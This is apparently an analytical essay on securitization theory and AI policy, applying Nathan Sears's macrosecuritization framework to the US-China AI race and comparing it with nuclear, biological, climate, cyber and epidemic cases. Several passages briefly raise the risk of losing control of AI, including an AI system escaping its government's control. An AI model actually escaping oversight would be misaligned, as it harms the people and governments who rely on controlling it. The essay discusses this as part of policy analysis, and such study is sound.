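It is somewhat more accurate to say that the race framing delayed official talks between the US and China than that it foreclosed cooperation. The Geneva meeting and the announcement of a new dialogue were 28 months apart, but part of that gap was due to the change of president, and an administration that disliked regulation at home had its own reasons not to hurry. Agreement was still possible, since the two governments set up an incident channel during some of the loudest race rhetoric of the decade.

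The evidence best supports the view that the race framing narrowed cooperation. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on human control of weapons and on warning each other about accidents, neither of which weakens either side's position in the race. They have agreed on nothing that would slow development, open laboratories to inspection or ease the supply of chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them, which would go well beyond what the two sides have announced. The race framing helps to explain why Washington has avoided such subjects, and Chan's account of Chinese priorities explains why Beijing has not pressed for a slowdown. Either reason would be enough to prevent a slowdown agreement, so the framing is fully responsible only for the absence of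 agreements that China would have accepted. The most likely candidates are small agreements on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the testing of models.

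## Does protecting the nation crowd out protecting humanity?

Great powers sometimes act together against a danger to everyone, but usually they don't. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, a year after winning a war as allies, but they agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, when each had enough nuclear warheads to destroy the other. The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his University of Toronto dissertation on why such cooperation is rare. He concluded that each government's fear of the others tends to crowd out concern about the shared danger, and he thought this was happening with AI.

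### Sears's two narratives

Sears argued that macrosecuritization needs the great powers to accept it. He saw two narratives competing within each of them. In what he called humanity securitization, the technology threatens everyone, so states should restrain themselves and accept limits on their sovereignty. In national securitization, a rival threatens the state, which therefore needs weapons, secrecy and a lead. The great powers can agree on joint measures if the humanity narrative prevails, but macrosecuritization fails if the national narrative does, because leaders then fear the rival more than the common danger.

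In his theory, three variables decide which narrative prevails: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much power the domestic groups promoting each narrative have and what they want, and what political leaders believe about the threat. His three in-depth case studies are atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published.

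Sears defended the dissertation in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), editors who had published his work. The United States imposed its first chip controls on China that month, and ChatGPT appeared a few weeks later. Sears died in a fire in Montreal the following March, aged 35. Most of the events to which others now apply his theory happened after he wrote it, so he cannot have shaped the theory to fit them.

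### The atomic bomb, 1942–1946

The United States started its atomic bomb project out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before using the bomb, so that the three countries could agree on controls. Both leaders refused, and they agreed to have Bohr investigated. By the end of that year Allied intelligence knew that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued.

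After Hiroshima, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Truman gave the plan to the financier Bernard Baruch, who told the United Nations in June that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Baruch added that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In July, during the talks, the American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The negotiations were deadlocked by the end of the year.

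All of Sears's variables were unfavorable. The war had destroyed the old balance of power, and the bomb was unsettling the new one. The scientists who wanted international control had less influence than the officials who wanted to keep the American monopoly. Truman was "only half persuaded" and Stalin seems never to have considered international control, according to *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of recent research on the bomb.

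Since all the variables favored the same outcome, the case fits the theory but doesn't show which variable mattered. A simpler explanation is that the Americans would not give up their bombs before inspections began, and the Soviets would not accept inspections until the bombs were gone. Even two governments that cared mainly about humanity could have reached the same deadlock, because whichever moved first had to trust the other.

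### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

In 1968 Britain suggested negotiating about biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which several armies wanted to keep. In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for a treaty. He warned that these weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations, which is close to what Sears meant by humanity securitization. The Soviet government had insisted on covering both kinds of weapon together but gave way in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, opened for signature in April 1972.

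Sears counted this as an agreement among great powers on an existential threat, and his variables fit the case reasonably well. The nuclear balance was more stable than in 1946, and biological weapons did little to change it. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who opposed biological weapons, had been a Harvard colleague of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The armed forces had little interest in keeping these weapons, which are slow and unreliable in battle.

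Nixon could protect both the nation and humanity by renouncing biological weapons. The United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly have helped its poorer enemies.

In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to Sears, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success. After signing it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history, the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders evidently didn't share the belief that these weapons were too dangerous for anyone to have. Belfield thinks limits on missile defense are a better example of great-power consensus. Those limits also involved national interests, since Washington and Moscow each wanted to preserve its ability to strike back.

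The absence of attacks also doesn't prove that the Convention worked. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says there is "no good explanation" for why armies and terrorists have almost never used biological agents. The technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak, so the taboo may be stronger than people assume.

An agreement that depends on national interests can also weaken when those interests change. Hoover Institution (2025) points out that differences in DNA might one day let an attacker target one group and spare another, which would undermine one of Nixon's three reasons for abandoning biological weapons. A government with that ability would have less to fear from an epidemic spreading back to its own people.

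### Aschenbrenner's argument and Futerman's reply

In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI systems would take over AI research within a few years and compress many years of progress into about one. He thought the resulting superintelligence would give its owner an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Above all, he feared that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before this burst of progress, because U.S. companies guarded their weights badly. He therefore expected the U.S. government to take charge of the work, in what he called the Project.

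In Aschenbrenner's argument, an American lead in AI would also protect the rest of the world, including from the danger of losing control of the technology. He argued that a country one or two months ahead would have no time for caution, whereas a lead of one or two years would let it spend an extra six months on alignment, prepare defenses against newly invented weapons and give its leaders time to think. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China a deal that shared the peaceful benefits of AI and restricted its dangerous uses.

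Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote the trust dilemma paper with Corin Katzke, used Sears's theory to reply to Aschenbrenner's essay the same year. He argued that the essay was helping to create the race Aschenbrenner claimed to describe. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". He also found that even in the conclusion, Aschenbrenner put duty to "the free world" first. Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly referred to the risk AI poses to humanity.

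These counts show little more than emphasis. Someone who sincerely believed that an American lead would keep the whole world safe would probably write an essay with similar totals. Futerman accepts that Aschenbrenner doesn't seem to be a plain nationalist, and places him under what Buzan and Wæver call inclusive universalism, a category of beliefs, including liberalism and communism, that promise to improve the world for everyone. But Futerman argues that such beliefs often look like national securitization in practice, as they did in the Cold War.

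He also argues, without relying on word counts, that Americans would gain a long lead only if they became convinced that AI supremacy was necessary for survival. To use that lead for safety, they would have to slow down while many of them still believed this. The atomic bomb project supports his view, because it continued after the German threat had gone. So does the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians believed in a Soviet lead that did not exist. Aschenbrenner's plan requires officials to treat a contest as a matter of national survival and then relax at the right moment, and he doesn't explain why they would.

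Futerman was more hopeful than the history of 1946 might suggest. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so neither government would have to give up a weapon its rival lacked. He noted that the Baruch Plan took only about a year to write and negotiate. He also thought that not declaring an emergency would delay superintelligence if only an emergency government project could pay for it. That argument fails if private companies can raise the money.

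His later work complicates his use of Sears. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would harm the United States itself, partly because rivals could steal the model weights and wipe out the lead. They write that perfect security is impossible because people make mistakes, take bribes and change loyalties. They also say that Washington can recognize the danger of a great-power war without abandoning its national interests. Their case for restraint is based on national security, so the national narrative does not always lead to a race.

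### What the theory can't settle

Sears wrote that macrosecuritization fails when someone credible warns of a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Because this definition partly depends on the result, saying that macrosecuritization failure leaves humanity in danger adds no information. Futerman made this mistake when he wrote that national securitization was "definitionally" dangerous. After a reader objected that definitions cannot prove facts about the world, he agreed that he had worded the point poorly. He could also imagine macrosecuritization failing while governments still acted effectively.

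The evidence that a national narrative causes states to respond too weakly is limited. Besides his three main cases, Sears looked more briefly at nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the movement to prohibit nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. According to Futerman's and Belfield's summaries, four of the ten cases were at least partial successes and six were failures. The ten cases are not independent, because four concern nuclear weapons, two concern the climate, and the same few governments decided nearly all of them. If each of the three variables is either favorable or unfavorable, they can combine in eight ways, and the three main cases can cover at most three of these.

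Some failures to protect humanity don't obviously involve national securitization. Governments have done too little about species loss, for example, though no one describes it as an attack by a foreign enemy. Economic costs explain this inaction at least as well as rivalry does. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) look at nuclear weapons and climate change and blame the system of separate states, in which policymakers are inclined to "eternalize" global threats. If a danger seems permanent, governments don't have to act on it in any particular year.

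*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the article behind the summary quoted above, builds on Sears but gives more weight to timing. When scientists invented the bomb, leaders disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had organized their defenses around the bomb, and giving it up had become difficult. Nuclear deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer but far more destructive if they happen. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, an invented figure, the risk would be about 4 percent over a president's four-year term and about 63 percent over a century. Each leader could therefore reasonably hope that the war would happen after they left office.

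According to the article, AI may follow the same pattern if alignment turns out to be a long, messy effort that can fail again after succeeding. Each step in development would then bring large profits and a small extra risk, and a company or government that cared mostly about the near future would keep going. This could happen even without a rival country. If so, persuading Washington and Beijing to fear each other less would remove only one of the reasons for going ahead.

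National pride may matter too. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, attributes the nuclear powers' unwillingness to disarm partly to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Lewis-Jones also argues that national security and humanity's security are often intertwined, since a state that neglects humanity's survival puts its own at risk.

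### When self-interest protects everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the term positive linkage for the possibility that a shared danger leads states to protect others while protecting themselves. Safeguards against biological weapons made with the help of AI are a good test, because an engineered virus would spread across borders. If an American company prevents its model from helping to design one, it protects people in Shanghai as well as in Chicago. The same is true of checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have treated such work as a matter of national security.

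A simple calculation shows how far positive linkage can go. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, and the pandemic would kill 1 percent of people everywhere (both numbers are invented). The United States has about 340 million people and the world about 8.2 billion, so on average the safeguard would save 3,400 Americans and 82,000 people worldwide. A US government that counted only its own citizens would buy the safeguard if saving 3,400 lives justified the price, and the rest of the world would benefit for free. It would reject a more expensive safeguard, even though about 24 times as many lives would be saved worldwide as in the United States.

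A race to lead in AI makes slow safeguards harder to justify. If a safeguard delays a new model by three months, and officials believe that the delay could lose the country its lead, they will weigh that loss against the safeguard's benefits. Protecting the nation then does crowd out protecting humanity, even though officials still care about pandemics. Safeguards that cause little delay, such as refusing a user's request for help with a virus, should survive a race much better than slow ones, such as months of testing before release.

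Some measures protect a nation without also protecting people elsewhere. A national vaccine stockpile helps only the people who receive the vaccine. A government may also keep quiet about a weakness in its own models to avoid showing an enemy where to look, so foreign developers whose models have the same weakness won't hear about it. Other countries can also mistake defensive research for a weapons program, especially under a treaty without inspections.

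Safeguards in one country are also of limited use if a developer elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally capable model that lacks them. That should give each government an interest in its rival's safety work, but American politicians treated DeepSeek's R1 mostly as a sign of Chinese progress, not as a release of powerful weights.

Shared interest has not yet produced a joint commitment on AI and biological weapons. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* considers a political pledge by the United States, China and Russia not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, and judges it unlikely for now. It attributes this to China and Russia being preoccupied and the Trump administration preferring to focus on trade and business, rather than to a race. The pledge would require almost no sacrifice, so its absence fits poorly with Sears's theory, which would lead one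 to look for a national narrative blocking it, and with the expectation that shared danger is enough. Governments may not be paying enough attention. CGSR recalls that American biosecurity policy had a clear direction two years earlier, when officials were still responding to COVID-19.

The risk of losing control of AI should link protecting the nation even more closely to protecting humanity, because a government whose own AI system escaped would be among the first victims. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this as the less familiar danger of an AI arms race, and leaders won't act on this shared interest if they don't recognize it.

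### Who speaks for humanity?

In a 2020 article, Sears proposed "existential security", a policy framework centered on humanity's survival. He warned that treating threats to that survival as matters of national security could make them worse. In reply, Hobson and Corry point out that declaring humanity to be in danger is itself a securitizing move, and that someone has to decide what humanity needs and what measures it justifies. In practice this is likely to be a few powerful governments and their experts, and the result might be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

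They also doubt that the language of security can be applied to the planet instead of the state without bringing along the habits of states. That language took its modern form around 1940, when governments, above all in Washington, began to speak of national security instead of war, and it has divided "us" from "them" ever since. If distant risks count as emergencies, emergency measures may also have no natural end. Their example is Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", in which the logic of protecting humanity leads to worldwide surveillance and preventive policing.

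The nuclear cases give some support to Hobson and Corry's worry. To Moscow, the Baruch Plan looked like a proposal to put uranium mines and factories under an authority the Soviet Union could not veto, in an organization where the Americans usually had a majority, while the United States kept the only bombs. The nonproliferation treaty of 1968, which Sears's theory counts as a success, recognizes five nuclear powers and asks every other member never to become one. It entrenched the position of those five but probably also helped keep the number of nuclear states small, so a measure can extend the power of a few governments and still make everyone safer.

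A limit on training frontier models would raise the same difficulty, because it would keep the leading country ahead even if the people proposing it cared only about humanity. China also appeals to humanity. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book on the country's security discourse, examines how appeals to humanity, civilization and nature have affected its domestic and international politics.

Sears took the objection seriously. In a September 2020 conversation that Belfield recounts, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences to create a single humanity. He thought that different communities might fear different dangers and want different remedies, so a global priority needed a global discussion. His theory nevertheless gives the decision to the great powers. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026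 has only two members, compared with twelve on the United Nations commission that debated the bomb in 1946.

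## What happened when climate change, cyberattacks and disease became security issues?

On April 17, 2007, the UN Security Council held its first debate on climate change. Britain chaired the Council that month, and its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, had called the debate. She told members that the issue concerned "our collective security" rather than narrow national security. This made her speech an attempt at macrosecuritization, and it raised the question of who may speak for humanity. Other officials had already made similar claims about computer networks and AIDS. All three campaigns began long enough ago that we can now see who accepted the claim, what they funded and what went wrong.

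### Climate change at the Security Council

Beckett argued that flooding, drought and crop failure would drive people from their homes and intensify competition for food, water and energy. More than 50 delegations took part in the debate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007). Papua New Guinea's representative, speaking for the Pacific islands, said that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. The French called climate change the "number one threat to mankind", the United Nations' magazine reported (2007).

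China's representative replied that the Council lacked expertise in the subject and was the wrong place for decisions that needed wide participation. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on the General Assembly. Every UN member has a vote in the Assembly, but only fifteen sit on the Council, and five of those can veto its resolutions. Security Council Report (2007), an organization that follows the Council's work, noted that an American initiative to debate AIDS in Africa had raised the same doubts in January 2000. The climate debate ended without a resolution.

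Over the next decade the Council acknowledged climate change in a general statement and in resolutions on particular conflicts, such as the one around Lake Chad. In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a broader resolution that would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risk a central part of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies. It involved no troops or sanctions, and 113 countries had co-sponsored it. Twelve members voted for it, India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. Russia's vote was a veto because Russia is a permanent member.

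The opponents objected more to the venue than to the draft's contents. India's representative said rich countries were trying to evade their responsibilities in the UN's climate negotiations, where developing countries wanted $1 trillion in finance. Russia's representative said the draft would divert attention from the real causes of conflict, and China's warned against the "securitization of climate issues", using the scholars' term. Kenya voted in favor but declined to co-sponsor because it thought the text needed broader agreement. Its representative asked why some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed weaker commitments at the climate conference in Glasgow a month earlier.

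The sponsors had expected trouble. France also voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it because it worried that a Russian veto would set back the whole subject, according to Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars. In Balzacq's terms, the empowering audience was any nine members, provided that none of the five permanent members voted against the draft, so one permanent member could defeat a move that most of the world supported.

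### The Pentagon takes up the climate and drops it

A more receptive audience was forming in Washington. In September 2006 the CNA Corporation, a research organization that works mostly for the US Navy, convened 11 retired generals and admirals to study how climate change affects security. Their report the following spring called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it would worsen instability in places that were already volatile. According to the Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), they recommended that military strategy take account of climate change, that the Defense Department assess its bases for rising seas, and that the United States help stabilize the climate. At an event about the report, a British diplomat said the approach was appealing because people see security as "an imperative, not an option" and prepare for the worst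 case.

Military officers were unusually credible securitizing actors on climate change because they were clearly not environmental campaigners. Their warnings also grew stronger. In 2014 the CNA board described climate change as a "catalyst for instability and conflict", according to IISD (2014), an environmental policy institute. During Trump's first term, his defense secretary, James Mattis, still called climate change a challenge for the whole government. In 2021 President Biden signed an order presenting it as a national security concern, and his Pentagon later asked Congress for about $3 billion for climate work in one year's budget.

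Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office in 2025. His new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the department was not in the business of "solving the global thermostat", according to WFAE's *Among the Trump administration's first Pentagon cuts* (2025). In March he canceled 91 social science projects, including some on how warming might affect migration or stability in Africa, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. National Security Heads Turn Away from Climate Research as Threats Mount*. He then ordered officials to remove references to climate change from mission statements and planning documents. The memo made exceptions for assessing how weather affects operations and for protecting bases against extreme weather, according to Scientific American's *Hegseth Orders Elimination of Climate Defense Planning*.

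The security framing helped climate work survive one skeptical administration but not the next. That framing rested mainly on presidential orders and the opinions of senior officials, which a new president can replace in weeks. Trump rejected the claim that climate change is a security issue, but he kept the same claim about AI even as he changed Biden's AI policies.

### Securitized, or managed as a risk?

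Scholars still disagree about whether anyone succeeded in securitizing climate change. By the strict Copenhagen test, no one did, because governments failed to strengthen the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, let alone take emergency measures. Von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2013) note in *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* that other scholars consider getting the issue to international bodies at all a success.

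They propose loosening the test, so that a threat need not be immediate or existential and an emergency measure can be anything that people would not otherwise consider legitimate. They then sort climate arguments into six types, by what is in danger (a territory, individual people or the planet) and by whether the speaker describes an imminent danger or a diffuse risk. The retired officers' warning about unstable regions describes an imminent danger to territory, while a call for early emissions cuts in case warming damages ecosystems everywhere describes a risk to the planet. Corry, who distinguishes risk from securitization, would count only the officers' warning as a securitizing move.

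Uchaev and Kvartalnov describe a tendency to treat a global threat as permanent, which supports the view that governments were managing a risk. They found it as early as the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, which produced the UN convention that India and China later defended as the proper forum. If they are right, the risk approach was in place 15 years before Beckett's debate, and the security campaign never replaced it.

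Von Lucke and colleagues also consider whether security language is one reason governments have done so little about emissions. If the danger is violence over water, a government can respond with border guards and aid to unstable regimes without cutting emissions from its power stations. The retired officers are a partial counterexample, because they also wanted the United States to help stabilize the climate. But the work that Hegseth spared in 2025 protected the military's own bases. Officials who have to cut a security program seem likely to keep the parts that defend their own institution.

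### Three patterns in cybersecurity

In 1998, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered the Pentagon's warnings about hackers and decided that cybersecurity did not need a separate category because it had no cascading effects on other security issues. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) replied that officials had successfully securitized it. They pointed to a commission on critical infrastructure that President Clinton set up in 1996, cybersecurity's place in the new Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy in 2003 and a cyber defense center that opened in Estonia in 2008 with NATO's backing. This evidence shows that legislators and allies took the issue seriously, but it does not quite show securitization in the strict sense, because governments also create commissions and strategies for ordinary policy areas such as tourism.

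Hansen and Nissenbaum describe three patterns that together set cybersecurity apart from other security issues. In the first, which they call *hypersecuritization*, speakers describe a chain of disasters that spreads almost instantly from computer networks to everything that depends on them. In a 1996 RAND exercise, for example, Russians looted Western banks electronically, viruses caused plane and train crashes, power failed at airbases and someone manipulated the stock market. Barry Buzan had coined the word for exaggerated threats, but Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition because nobody can tell whether a threat is exaggerated without knowing its real size.

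Hypersecuritization depends heavily on predictions of future disasters. Cold War planners could refer to Hiroshima, but people who warned about cyberattacks had no such event, so they borrowed one and spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Without a precedent, speakers are easy to accuse of exaggerating, but their warnings are also hard to dismiss because nobody can prove that the disaster will not happen. The same is true of warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

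In the second pattern, *everyday security practices*, officials and companies connect the disaster to ordinary experience. People find it easier to believe that attackers could loot a bank after a thief has used their own credit card number online. OnGuard Online, a website from the US Federal Trade Commission and its partners, warned that sharing files could expose people to viruses, lawsuits and mislabeled pornography. Such advice treats each user as a partner in national defense but also as a weak point, since attackers can use a careless person's computer without the owner noticing. Some FBI officials suggested that computer owners should need a license, as drivers do.

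The third pattern is *technification*, which presents an issue as a matter for technical experts and therefore as politically neutral. Hansen and Nissenbaum's main example comes from Estonia. In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn. Many ethnic Russians protested, one person died and the police arrested 1,300. Attackers then shut down the websites of the president, parliament, newspapers and the two largest banks by flooding them with traffic. Estonian officials called it terrorism, and the press quoted many expert statements about the attack, including a claim that it had infected up to a quarter of the world's computers. With the problem defined as hacking, engineers became the people to consult, and the grievances of the Russian minority hardly appeared in the government's account to the foreign press.

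The Estonian government's securitizing move partly succeeded. Its main audience was NATO, whose members agree in Article 5 of its founding treaty that an attack on one is an attack on all. The allies declined to treat the incident as a military attack, partly because nobody could trace it to the Russian state. One newspaper observed that "in Estonia no one died". But the allies sent experts, adopted a cyber defense policy within about a year, and agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could in principle trigger Article 5.

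Handing cybersecurity to security agencies later caused harm. The US National Security Agency had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could use it for spying. Unknown hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. North Korean hackers used it the next month in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russian military hackers used it in June in NotPetya, which cost companies worldwide billions of dollars. An agency that both defends networks and breaks into them has a reason to leave everyone's networks a little less safe. Governments that test AI models for dangerous abilities through their intelligence services could face the same temptation.

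### What became of the rules for states

In 1998, Russia first proposed that the UN take up information security. In July 2015, a group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms of state conduct. Under these norms, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack its computer emergency response teams. The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December. Within days, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

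The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, mainly over how the right of self-defense and the laws of war apply to cyberattacks. The General Assembly then created two parallel groups, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021, and in July 2025 member states agreed to make the discussions permanent. They also set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact in an emergency. Diplomats have maintained the norms for a decade, including during a war in Europe, but have not made them binding or found a way to verify compliance.

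Agreements between pairs of rivals have had similarly mixed results. In September 2015, while the United States was threatening sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security firms reported fewer Chinese intrusions over the following year, but by 2018 American officials were saying China had broken its promise. The United States and Russia had agreed in 2013 to set up a direct line for cyber incidents. According to American press reports, Obama's officials used that arrangement in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, after much of the interference had already taken place.

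The incident channel that the United States and China announced for AI in 2026 resembles this one. A channel lets governments pass on a warning or deny responsibility during a crisis, but it gives neither side a new reason to stop, and the side that receives the warning may already know what happened.

### AIDS and Ebola

On January 10, 2000, Vice President Al Gore chaired the first Security Council meeting on a health issue. The Clinton administration argued that AIDS was destroying armies, economies and governments in Africa. In July the Council adopted Resolution 1308, warning that the epidemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". Most of the resolution dealt with training, testing and protecting UN peacekeepers. Scholars often call this the moment when AIDS became a security issue, though the Council gave nobody emergency powers.

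Stefan Elbe of the University of Sussex set out the arguments for and against treating AIDS as a security issue. In favor, he argued that any full account of the pandemic had to include its security dimensions, and that recognizing them could bring the international response up to the scale of the problem. He added that armed forces could help because soldiers were both at high risk of infection and likely to spread the virus.

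In a 2006 article, Elbe objected that security language could move the response to HIV/AIDS from civil society to military and intelligence organizations with the power to override the rights of people living with HIV. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first because they keep the state running. Help for other countries would depend on the donor's interest instead of altruism, and calling the illness an overwhelming threat would undo years of effort to reduce the stigma. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not settle the dilemma of whether to frame HIV/AIDS as a security issue, though being aware of the dilemma might help people limit the damage.

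Later events fit neither side of his argument very well. Funding for AIDS rose enormously, with a new Global Fund in 2002 and an American program the next year worth $15 billion over five years. But George W. Bush presented that program to Congress as a work of mercy, and an Indian manufacturer had made mass treatment affordable in 2001 by offering a year's drugs for about $350, when Western companies had been charging more than $10,000. The security framing may have helped win votes in Washington, but most of the money went through clinics, health ministries and charities, and the military did not take charge.

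*Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* considers whether to call only fast-spreading diseases security issues, to avoid weakening the word "security". That rule would exclude AIDS, losing the chance that governments would spend more out of self-interest in the countries where the disease is most common. Ebola would easily qualify. On September 18, 2014, as the epidemic in West Africa grew each week, the UN Security Council unanimously declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security in Resolution 2177, which a record 130 countries co-sponsored.

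Within days, the UN set up its first emergency health mission. The United States sent nearly 3,000 troops to Liberia. In April 2015, The New York Times reported that the 11 treatment centers those troops built had treated only 28 Ebola patients, because cases had fallen sharply before the centers opened. The Council had also asked governments to lift travel restrictions on the affected countries, but Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to those countries' citizens in October. Soldiers sometimes made things worse. In August 2014, a month before the resolution, Liberian troops fired on residents of a quarantined district of Monrovia, and a teenage boy died.

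Of these cases, the Ebola resolution is still the clearest example of an audience accepting a security claim made on behalf of everyone. No permanent member had an interest in the virus spreading, and the measures were temporary and required little of the great powers. Governments that had agreed at the UN that Ebola threatened everyone still closed their own borders first when their voters grew frightened.

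### Indonesia keeps its flu samples

For half a century, countries had sent flu viruses to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization, which used them to track outbreaks and choose strains for vaccines. By the end of 2006, more people had died of avian flu in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples after she learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without asking permission. Indonesia would have had to buy that vaccine at a price few of its people could afford, and rich countries might have bought the whole supply first.

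Wealthy governments had been presenting avian flu as a threat to the whole world, and now described Indonesia's decision as a danger to global health security. Supari also invoked security, asserting Indonesia's sovereignty over its viruses and suggesting that the United States might use them to make weapons. She noted that scientists had stored the genetic data at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. There is no evidence that anyone made such weapons, but the appeals to security had given both sides a reason to refuse to compromise.

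The dispute ended in 2011, when the World Health Organization's members adopted a negotiated framework under which countries share flu viruses with pandemic potential. In return, manufacturers that use the virus-sharing network together pay $28 million a year and promise some of their vaccines or other products for poorer countries. During the dispute, surveillance of the most dangerous flu strain was patchy in the country where scientists most needed it.

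A global system for reporting AI incidents could run into the same difficulty. If many countries report attacks by AI systems to a shared center, and a few American and Chinese companies use the reports to improve their products, the countries that supplied the data will ask for something in return, perhaps cheap access to the defenses. The organizers could answer that humanity's security is at stake, but that argument did not persuade Supari.

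### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

A few weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The Bush administration told Congress that terrorists might use biological weapons on a much larger scale, and Congress agreed almost at once. Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from roughly $600 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which promised drug companies a buyer for medicines against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, because no one else would buy them. In 2006 Congress created BARDA, a permanent agency for developing such products.

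Other audiences were harder to convince. In December 2002 Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, in case terrorists had obtained the virus. Only about 40,000 agreed. Hospitals and nurses weighed a vaccine with known side effects against an attack they considered improbable. The president and Congress could fund the plan without these workers' consent, but they needed it to carry out the vaccinations.

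Biodefense also displaced other work and created new dangers. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained to the director of the National Institutes of Health that money was going to a few exotic agents at the expense of common microbes, though the institutes' leaders disputed their figures. Universities built so many high-security laboratories that Congress's auditors found no agency that knew how many there were. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove the source of the spores. If the FBI was right, the government's response to the attack greatly increased the number of people with the same kind of access the attacker had.

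The money did have a lasting benefit. Congress had created BARDA largely out of fear of terrorists, but when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the agency already had the staff, contracts and legal powers to pay for vaccines quickly, and it funded several of the successful ones. Some AI safety advocates might hope for a similar result, in which offices that governments set up to beat a rival also learn to deal with accidents.

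### How far the comparisons hold for AI

Speed is one of four differences that affect how much AI policy can borrow from these cases. Climate damage builds up over decades, so no single year looked decisive and governments could postpone action. A cyberattack can spread in minutes and a flu pandemic in weeks. Companies take months to train an AI model, which may then do harm in seconds. The months of training leave time for ordinary legislation, if legislators act before the harm.

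Of the three, cybersecurity most resembles AI because private companies own much of the technology in both cases. American companies owned most of the networks and knew more about them than the government did, so officials declared them partners and shared the responsibility and the cost. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a government can issue orders to them directly, as Washington did when it required licenses for foreign users of Anthropic's models. It could not do the same with millions of computer owners. AI developers also have more power to shape the rules than any single network owner had.

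The three cases also differed in whether there was a named rival. Climate change had none, so the military had little to act against except its consequences. Estonia had a suspect in the cyberattacks against it but no proof, which was enough to get a defense center but not a declaration of collective defense. Biodefense received money fastest, after a real attack and while Americans feared a known enemy. AI already has a named rival in China, but there has been no attack on the scale of September 11. Judging by biodefense and cybersecurity, this should make it easy to get money and new agencies but hard to get binding international limits.

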